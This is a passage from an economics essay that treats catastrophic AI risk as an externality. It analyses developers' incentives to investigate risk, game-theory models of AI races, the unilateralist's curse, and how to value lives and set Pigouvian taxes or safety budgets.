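Barnett proposes investigation as the remedy for error, but a developer's small share of the loss also weakens its reason to investigate. Suppose the thousand insiders don't know whether their project carries no risk or a 2% risk, but could find out by running a study. If they value their own lives at $10 million each, a 2% risk costs them $200 million, far less than the $10 billion they stand to gain. They would go ahead whatever the result, so the study is worth nothing to them.

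At $1 billion a life, a 2% risk would cost the developers $20 billion, so they would stop. They break even on average without the study. If the study is done, they keep the $10 billion half the time and stop the other half, so they would pay up to $5 billion for it. That is a large research budget, but it is tiny compared with the $800 trillion that the study would save everyone else in expectation.

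Ignorance and externality are different problems, as Barnett says, but an externality can cause ignorance. A developer that would not change course whatever it learned about the danger has no reason to investigate, so it may sincerely believe that the danger is small. Publicly funded research can correct that belief, but it won't change the decision of insiders who know the true risk and still expect to gain more than they themselves would lose. Changing their decision requires some further incentive or rule.

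### If someone else will take the risk anyway

Grace gives a second reason to doubt that a developer's own exposure will deter it. A person who expects others to take the same risk sees little downside in taking it herself, because refusing would not make her much safer. If many people choose independently whether to use dangerous AI systems, and each expects that enough others will use them to eventually destroy humanity, then even those who would refuse if they were deciding for everyone have a reason to use them.

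In *Marginal risk is BS*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger argues against a version of this reasoning, which judges an AI system only by how much danger it adds to what other developers are already creating. He argues that if a biology laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, finding another laboratory that is just as careless does not excuse it. The standard also lets the danger build up, because ten companies that each add one percentage point of risk a month together add about ten.

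A reader of Krueger's essay replied with an example that shows how little another developer can appear to add to the risk. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed has a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough to prevent disaster. With one developer, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. A second developer raises it to 86.4%, and a third adds less than 3 percentage points, bringing it to 89.28%.

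This weakens deterrence at high risks, where it should be strongest. By the formula above, a lone developer facing a 72% chance of death would gain from building only if success made life more than three and a half times as good. The third developer survives with probability 13.6% if it stays out and 10.72% if it joins, so it gains from joining if surviving with a project of its own is at least 27% better than surviving without one.

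A Pigouvian tax has the same problem. If the government charged each of the three for the risk it adds, taking the other two as given, the charges would cover 3 × 2.88 = 8.64 percentage points in total. That is less than a tenth of the risk they create together, so each might pay the tax and continue.

Krueger conceded that his rough estimate of each developer's share had been too simple. But he pointed out that if a single project is that dangerous, the first developer has good reason not to start. The situation then resembles a stag hunt, in which each party would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. Formal models of such races differ in how far a shared danger restrains the competitors. In the model in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared danger does not affect the choice between moving first and waiting.

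### The most optimistic party decides

A developer may also go ahead because it believes the risk is lower than its rivals think. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, remarking that a few of them "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin was exposed to the harm because he lived off grazing land himself. Many other people could have released rabbits but had not, and it took only one person who thought it was a good idea to cause the damage.

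*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate a general problem. Several parties can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the group, and each judges the action independently, with some error. A harmful action still goes ahead if just one of them overestimates its value enough to take it, even though their average judgement may be sound.

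In the model, no party is selfish or biased. The action has a true value V, and each party's estimate is V plus a random error. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A party acts when its estimate is positive, so its error has to exceed 1, which happens about 16% of the time. With N parties, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.84^N, which is 29% for two parties, about 50% for four and 82% for ten.

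The model is relevant here because full exposure to the harm would make developers something like these altruists. If each insider felt the whole $800 trillion as a personal loss, the externality would be gone, but the most optimistic developer would still go ahead too often.

Each party can protect itself by assuming that its choice is decisive because all the others have declined to act. In that case, the others' evidence was probably unfavourable. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make each party when the action is as likely to be good as bad, and when true values vary about as much as the errors in estimating them. A lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero. With two parties, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

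*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives this correction more weight. Suppose five researchers are each deciding whether to publish a risky paper. Publishing is equally likely to be good or bad, and each researcher has a private impression that is right 75% of the time. If one of them has a favourable impression, she should think publishing is 75% likely to be good, based on that impression alone. But if the other four would have published on a favourable impression and did not, she should lower her estimate to about 4%. Acting on one's own impression is therefore irrational if everyone else does so.

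A rule of always staying silent would fail too, because silence would then carry no information and a researcher could trust her own impression again. In equilibrium, each of 15 researchers publishes about 15% of the time when her impression is favourable. The chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper is then about 43%, compared with 99% if they all follow their impressions. A majority vote would reach the wrong decision less than 2% of the time.

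Real people seem to fall between the two. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Participants usually imposed risky events on the group too often. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The leading AI developers are few and know the stakes are high, which should help. But a developer that expects its rivals to go ahead may not feel solely responsible for a bad outcome.

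Institutions can help too. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects. She should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch dangers she might have missed. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three descriptions.

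How badly the curse affects AI also depends on whether developers' errors are independent. Developers read much of the same research and use similar methods, so they may tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance in the model that at least one of ten developers acts wrongly would fall from 82% to 16%, the same as for a single developer. But their agreement would then be poor evidence that they were right, and a vote among them would not correct their errors.

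Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing evidence, acting more cautiously, or deferring to a group decision. American microbiologists deferred to a group decision in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference agreed on guidelines the next year. One objection is that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the successes may be easier to remember than the failures, and that people once deferred to authority much more than they do now.

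They also see a problem with limiting the vote to those who can act. Some people cannot act because they decided long ago that the project was a bad idea and never acquired the means. In AI, those people include anyone who didn't found a company because they thought the technology too dangerous, so a vote among developers would leave out many of the pessimists.

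## Game-theory models of a race in which a catastrophe hits every competitor

Developers who agree about the danger and know that a disaster would kill them too may still go ahead because each expects a rival to do so. Results from formal models of such races differ on whether a larger catastrophe would restrain the competitors, mostly because the models rest on different assumptions about what a rival will do and whether one competitor's restraint makes anyone safer.

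*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how careful to be, and care slows it down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, explains that only the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster, and a disaster destroys all the value. The model also includes "enmity", meaning how much a team minds losing to a rival that builds AI safely.

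A team might have a 40% chance of winning the race and, if it wins, a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Skimping on safety would change those chances to 60% and 80%. If its rival wins, the chance of avoiding disaster is 90%. For the team, winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If losing to a safe rival is also worth 0, skimping raises the team's expected payoff from 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If losing to a safe rival is worth 0.8, skimping lowers the expected payoff from 0.79 to 0.77, so the team keeps its precautions. Disaster is equally bad for the team in both cases, but the team skimps in the first because it considers losing to a safe rival just as bad.

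### Why the catastrophe cancels out

Tan reaches a starker result. Two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of AGI if it turns out to be safe, π the probability that it does, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each country. The leader also pays an investment cost I, and the follower gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are:

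- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because the follower suffers the disaster even though it hasn't deployed anything. This loss therefore cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however large D is.

These payoffs imply three thresholds. To calculate them, suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the investment costs 1, the probability of safety is 0.8, and each country loses 100 in a catastrophe.

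- Above the preemption threshold, I/((1 − 2S)π), leading is better than following. Here it is 1/0.8 = 1.25.
- Above the survival threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), the leader expects to gain from deploying. Here it is 21/0.8 = 26.25.
- Above the planner's threshold, (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, the two countries together expect to gain. Here it is 41/0.8 = 51.25.

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region" because a country there deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe widens this region. Doubling D to 200 raises the survival threshold to 51.25 but leaves the preemption threshold at 1.25.

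Tan contrasts this with the Cold War. A country that held back from a nuclear first strike could expect to survive if it could credibly threaten to retaliate, so its payoff from waiting was about 0, and D stayed in the comparison. With the numbers above, the country would strike only if a successful strike were worth more than 26.25.

A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI would be 80% safe and its rival's only 75% safe, deploying first reduces its expected catastrophe loss from 25 to 20. This reduction of 5 exceeds the investment cost of 1, so the country would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing. The reduction grows with D, so the countries that worry most about catastrophe may race hardest.

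### If both countries wait

All these comparisons assume that at least one country is about to deploy. At V = 10, the leader gets 8 − 20 − 1 = −13 and the follower gets −20, so leading is better than following. But if neither country deploys, both get 0. A country that expects its rival to wait would lose 13 by deploying, so it waits too. Both countries waiting is therefore also an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

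The table extends this test to other values of V. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to be the leader.

| Value of safe AGI | Deploy while the rival waits | Wait while the rival deploys | Both rush | Both wait | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20.2 | −20 | −20.1 | 0 | Neither deploys |
| 10 | −13 | −20 | −16.5 | 0 | Either both wait or both rush |
| 30 | +3 | −20 | −8.5 | 0 | Both rush, though both would prefer to wait |
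| 60 | +27 | −20 | +3.5 | 0 | Both rush, and the planner would also deploy |

The countries' problem is trust at V = 10, but at V = 30 it is an ordinary externality. The leader gains 3 by deploying, so it deploys even if it is certain the rival will wait, and this imposes an expected loss of 20 on the rival. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The planner's threshold is higher than the survival threshold because the planner counts both countries' losses (2D), while the leader counts only its own.

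The planner in this model still ignores everyone outside the two countries. If eight other countries would each lose 100 in a catastrophe and gain nothing from success, the threshold for a planner who counted all ten countries would be (1 + 0.2 × 1,000)/0.8 = 251.25.

The size of the catastrophe also matters when a country is unsure what its rival will do. At V = 10 and D = 100, a country should rush only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to do so. If D is 1,000, the threshold is 98%. A larger catastrophe therefore restrains countries that have even a little trust in each other. Its size has no effect on the decision only when a country is certain its rival will deploy.

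Such certainty can be justified. Suppose both countries know that V will grow to 30 while the probability of safety stays at 0.8. At 30 they will both rush, for an average payoff of −8.5 each. A country could do better by deploying alone at V = 25 and losing only 1, so both rush then, for an average of −10.5. Knowing that, each would rather deploy alone at V = 20 and lose 5. This reasoning moves the rush earlier and earlier, back towards the preemption threshold of 1.25.

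This unravelling depends on the probability of safety staying constant. If waiting until V reached 30 also raised that probability to 99%, each country could then expect to gain about 13 from the race, and neither would want to deploy earlier at a loss. Tan lets safety improve with time, but the thresholds are based on payoffs at a single moment, so they leave out the value of waiting for that improvement.

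### A race that has not yet begun

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models an earlier stage, when two countries are still choosing how fast to develop AGI. Each either keeps a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less on reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Both countries lose c if either accelerates.

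Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 30%. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| | Rival keeps the baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the baseline pace | 60 | 44 − c |
| Accelerate | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival accelerates (the right-hand column), c cancels, as it does for Tan, and accelerating is better by 16 however dangerous it is. If the rival keeps the baseline pace (the left-hand column), a country can avoid the danger altogether by doing the same, so accelerating gains 16 but loses c. When c is below 16, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. When c is above 16, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, and both countries prefer it to mutual acceleration. In general, the threshold for c is (0.5 − x)(A − B).

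Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the period before a race, and that once a race has begun, a country should take its rival's acceleration as given. Whether that is true of AI depends on facts outside both models. The answer also affects whether a limited disaster would serve as a warning. Tan predicts that it would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a disaster that raised both countries' estimate of c from 10 to 30 would make restraint possible, although each would still need a reason to think that the other had raised its estimate too.

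*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Its model includes a separate term for how badly the loser fares, which depends partly on how hostile the two countries are. A country that expects life to be tolerable if its rival wins has more reason to fear an uncontrolled AI than to fear losing the race.

Tan assumes that a second racer adds no danger, as do Abraham and colleagues. That may be wrong if the loser's system can also cause a disaster. If, in the table above, one accelerating country causes a loss of 30 and two cause a loss of 50, a country facing an accelerating rival gets 60 − 50 = 10 by joining in and 44 − 30 = 14 by holding back. Restraint is then best whatever the rival does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, has a discussion below it in which its author makes the same point. If only the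 winner's AI can cause the disaster, pausing is better whatever the rival does only when disaster is certain. If a loser's AI can cause it too, pausing can be better whatever the rival does over a much wider range.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose each round whether to accelerate or hold back, until one of them reaches AGI. A country can then punish a rival that accelerates by accelerating in every later round. The threat works only if there are likely to be later rounds, because reaching AGI ends the game. If AGI is far off, restraint can last, provided each country does better in the meantime under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration. As AGI comes closer, the threat weakens and the prize for arriving first matters more. Punishment also requires that each country can detect when the other has accelerated.

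### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the externality from the competition for a prize and estimates how much each contributes. In the model, three AI companies pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three own.

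The danger doesn't cancel out in this model, because a lab that slows down makes the whole industry somewhat safer. Safety research continues during the delay, so people know more about how to control each new level of capability when it arrives. Delay also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer, which adds some risk. Without any progress in safety research, slowing down would only increase the risk.

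Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe strikes if it has not yet happened. A hazard of 1% a month accumulates to 12% over a year, which corresponds to an 11% probability of catastrophe. The "value of a month" is the amount of accumulated hazard that one more month of delay removes. Labs slow down until that value falls to a threshold, which depends on what they lose by delaying and how much of the benefit of delay they take into account.

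A common pace rule limits every competitor at once. If it delays all three labs by a month, each lab receives its profits a month later, at a cost Gan sets at r = 0.25%. No lab falls behind a rival, so the delay is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25% of hazard.

A lab that slows down alone removes only a third as much hazard, because the other two carry on. It still gives up the full 0.25%, so the value of a month has to be at least three times as high for slowing down to be worthwhile. That threshold is Nr = 0.75%, where N is the number of labs. The extra 0.5% is the hazard externality, the part of the danger from one lab's speed that falls on the others. A month of delay by one lab protects all three equally, but that lab counts only its own protection.

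The lab also risks losing the commercial prize. In Gan's baseline, the prize makes up half of the industry's value (π = 0.5, a different π from Tan's). The contest sensitivity, which determines how much a head start helps, is κ = 0.075 a month, so a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time instead of 33%. At the margin, a month of delay costs a lab κ(N − 1)π/N = 2.5% in lost chances of winning, in addition to the 0.25%. Multiplying the total of 2.75% by three gives the full hurdle, Nr + κ(N − 1)π, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

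The contest effect is the chance of winning that a lab loses when a rival speeds up. One lab's gain is another's loss, as with a pecuniary externality. But the labs create real danger by racing for the prize, without making it any larger.

### Splitting the gap between racing and coordination

Gan takes the starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. With these figures, the model gives the following results.

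| | Hurdle for a month of delay | Share of computing power spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Hazard externality removed, contest kept | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Contest removed, hazard externality kept | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Coordination lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points and stretches takeoff to 69 months. Removing the contest alone lowers the probability by 63 points, or 91% of the total reduction. But if the hazard externality is removed first, the probability falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it by only about 27 more points, or 39% of the total. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that counts a third of the danger behaves as if every private gain from speed, including a better chance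 at the prize, were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

The second row shows the effect of a Pigouvian tax that charges each lab for the danger it imposes on the other two. Such a tax would remove the hazard externality but leave the contest in place. In this example, it would cut the probability of catastrophe by more than half, but the labs would still run more than five times the risk they would choose together.

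The split also depends on how dangerous takeoff is. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, coordination lowers that chance to about 4%. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second, an average of 44%. At this lower risk, the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap on average.

All of these figures are illustrative. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability, then chooses the contest sensitivity that produces this split. Gan therefore attributes to the contest whatever discounting and the hazard externality don't explain. This means the calibration cannot distinguish labs that want to win from labs that underestimate the danger. If labs believed that a month of delay removed only 0.75% of hazard when it really removed 8.3%, they would race just as fast with no prize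 to compete for.

The benchmark is also narrow because Gan leaves out the losses of everyone outside the labs and the benefits to customers. The 6% is therefore the risk that three well-coordinated companies would choose for their own profit, and it is far above the 0.28% limit of Growiec and Prettner's planner. A tax based on the harm to the whole world would be far larger than one based on the harm to two rival labs, and might also outweigh the incentive to win the contest.

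The fit also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or has less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe. In those cases, no value of contest sensitivity makes labs settle on spending half of their computing power on capability.

### How the number of competitors matters

In Gan's model, adding labs speeds up the race because each lab counts a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. The hurdle for a month of delay rises from 5% with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. Gan assumes that every new lab brings its own computing power and, initially, that the number of labs does not affect the total danger at a given pace. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan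 calculates.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, which raises the chance of disaster. They also find that firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when the market is below a critical size, but that above this size they race even though they expect reaching AGI to make them worse off.

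The second result resembles Tan's suicide region, for a similar reason. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that because firms that stay out suffer the disaster anyway, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms in this position may ask for industry-wide rules out of self-interest, since common limits would relieve the pressure on all of them. Giving firms more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. When there are few competitors, extra resources can leave each of them enough to spend on safety as well as speed.

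A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), players compete for a prize through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. These players share one threshold, whereas the firms in the 2026 model divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Theory alone therefore doesn't show that merging AI companies would make the race safer, because the effect depends on where the danger comes from and what happens to the merged companies' resources.

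### Competitors that can see each other stop

The models also differ on how information affects the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger increases when teams know more about one another. Each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the others. A team that knows it is tied with its rival knows that a small cut in safety could win the race. If competitors can watch each other and respond, information can reduce the danger.

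*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. The danger comes from advancing, so it ends when both have stopped. If another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 5% and carries a 3% chance of ending them, the firm continues even if its rival has stopped. If that chance is 6%, the firm prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too.

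When each firm immediately sees what the other does, the race cannot continue past the point where a firm would stop if its rival had already stopped. At that point, either firm can stop first, knowing that the other will see this and have no reason to continue alone. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, the first to stop lacks this assurance. Racing forever, which makes disaster certain, can then be an equilibrium.

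The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts its rival to stop. If each thinks its rival is likely enough to be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both are in fact reasonable. At intermediate levels of trust, firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. At these levels, faster detection can make the outcome worse before further gains in speed improve it, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

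In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and resume development. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development. Both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

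The result depends on the hazard of racing, expressed as a single average rate:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster by this amount, which more than makes up for the danger to them.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will.

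In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, two level firms each get 0.40 per unit of current profit if they both keep pace with safety, and 0.34 if they both race. But a firm with a small lead over a rival that will race regardless gets 0.345 by racing on and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off if both kept pace with safety.

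A large enough danger thus rules out unconditional racing in this model, but never in Tan's. The danger here depends on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety, so the leader can make everyone safe for a time by slowing down. The follower in Tan's model cannot reduce the danger, because the leader has already deployed.

The low-hazard case most resembles pollution. The firms have no trust problem, because they know they are better off racing. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits in a disaster, so harm to anyone else doesn't affect the outcome. They note that firms that took wider losses into account would find it easier to keep pace.

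Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm's new capabilities become visible only when it deploys them, it can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate hazards, keeping pace may then be sustainable only if the delay before the rival notices is short enough, while at high hazards it is sustainable whatever the delay.

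## Putting a price on extinction or permanent loss of control

The firms in these race models count only their own losses. A Pigouvian tax would make them count everyone else's too. To set the tax, a government needs to know how much an activity adds to the probability of catastrophe and the monetary value of the harm the catastrophe would do to other people.

### Compensating people who may be dead

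In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that help some people and hurt others. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. The factory's order at 16 passes because the factory gains 6 and could cover the laundry's loss of 4, but the order at 12 fails because the factory gains only 2. A Pigouvian tax blocks exactly the orders that fail this test.

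In "Trying to Value a Life" (1978), John Broome argued that the compensation test breaks down when people die. Suppose a new road would save a million drivers $1,000 each but would certainly kill one of them. If planners knew who would die, they would have to ask what she would accept in exchange for certain death, and probably no finite sum would be enough. The road would then fail the test however useful it was. Planners don't know who will die, so they ask what each driver would accept for a one-in-a-million risk of death. At $10 million a life, the answer is $10, and the road passes easily. Broome thought that not knowing who will die should not make such a difference, since the planners know that somebody will die and that no money could compensate that person.

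The standard reply is that people have to judge a policy by what they know when they choose it. Every driver gains $1,000 and takes on a risk she would accept for $10, so all of them would vote for the road, including the one who will die on it. People accept small risks for modest benefits whenever they drive to work.

Extinction weakens both arguments. Broome's objection relies on a certain death, whereas a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone will probably kill nobody. But if it does kill everyone, there will be no winners left to compensate anyone, even in principle. The reply relies on the risk being small, and a 1% risk is 10,000 times the risk from the road. At $10 million a life, each person would want $100,000 to accept it, which is more than annual US GDP per person. The $10 million figure comes from much smaller risks, so it may not apply to one this large.

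### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, accepts the $10 million figure and works out what it implies. His model has one representative person with income y. She spends x of it on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest, c. The risk, δ(x), falls as x rises. If she survives, the rest of her life is worth V, which she discounts by a factor β because it lies in the future. She therefore chooses x to maximise

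u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where u(c) is the welfare she gets from consuming c. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the value of the same dollar spent on safety, which is the reduction in risk times the value of the life it protects. If the right side were larger, she should move money from consumption to safety.

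Jones rearranges this to give the share of income, s, that should go to safety:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life in years of consumption.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. For a rough lower bound, Jones sets effectiveness at 0.01 and the risk at 1%. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so about 1.8% of GDP should go to safety.

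His fuller version assumes a one-off extinction risk of 1% after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This is much higher than 1.8% mainly because effectiveness at that level of spending is 0.275 rather than 0.01. Changing one assumption at a time gives a wide range of results.

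| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2 |

Sometimes the right amount to spend on safety is zero, because even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of protection. Jones's approximate test for this multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. Spending is worthwhile only if the product is above 1. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. With an initial risk of 0.1% it falls to 0.3, so the best policy is to spend nothing.

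Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and varying the other assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs. The average depends on the ranges he chose, and drawing the risk from between 0% and 10% raises the average to 20.7%. In a later version, published as a chapter in a University of Chicago Press book, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

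### One person who stands for everybody

These figures are budgets for safety, not estimates of what a government should charge a developer. In Jones's model, the same representative person creates the risk, pays to reduce it and dies if it strikes, so there is no externality.

An externality appears when countries decide separately how much to spend on safety. Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries, and each expects the others to spend nothing. A dollar of safety spending protects all ten, but the country that spends it counts only its own tenth of the benefit. This lowers the baseline figure in Jones's test from 3 to 0.3, so each country spends nothing, although together they would choose to spend 15.8% of GDP.

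Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that Jones does not say who would do the spending, and compares AI with asteroids. She estimates that a US programme costing about $3 billion cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each, compared with Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million for the same horizon. Chevalier's estimate is rough, and she says that less favourable assumptions about the technology would raise the cost per life, but the gap is large. A lack of public support does not explain the gap, since only 9% of American adults in a 2023 Pew survey thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

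Jones's own comparison suggests the opposite. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Chevalier suggests that who benefits may partly explain the difference. People who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that deflects an asteroid or makes AI safer protects everyone, so other countries can leave it to pay. She also considers two other possible explanations: people may not regard extinction as being as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, or they may be poor at judging tiny probabilities.

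### How much risk faster growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Another year of use is worthwhile if the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below 10%/1% = 10. That value is about 6 in the United States and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money benefits them less.

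How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. People should then use the AI for 40 years, by which time they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cutoff is 10%/2% = 5, which is below 6, so they should not use the AI at all. With γ at 1, the recommended period of use therefore drops from 40 years to zero when the yearly risk rises by one percentage point, and nobody can measure that risk.

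Jones also calculated the largest one-off risk worth taking, by comparison with ordinary growth of 2% a year.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Unlimited wealth barely raises the limit on acceptable risk when γ is 2 or 3, because welfare then has a ceiling. With γ at 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the welfare that infinite consumption would give her. If her consumption would otherwise stay the same, she should accept a 1% risk of death in exchange for 6.5% more consumption for life, and a 10% risk only if her consumption tripled. No amount of money would compensate her for a risk above one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would give her part of the remaining seventh anyway, which lowers the limit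 to the 7.1% in the table. In this model, Broome's point about certain death therefore applies to any risk above 7.1%.

Longer life raises the limit on acceptable risk much more, since it directly offsets the risk of death. It is also why Bostrom would accept risks of up to 97%, while Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept no more than 0.28%. Even if everyone agreed on how dangerous AI was, a government would have to choose among such limits before it could set a tax.

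### When nobody knows the probability

Suppose a government values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million and wants to tax a training run, the computing job that produces a new AI model. If the run adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the tax should be 0.000001 × 8 billion × $10 million = $80 billion. If the added chance is 1 in 100 million, the tax should be $800 million, which a large developer might pay without changing its plans. If the added chance is 1 in 10,000, the tax should be $8 trillion, which amounts to a ban.

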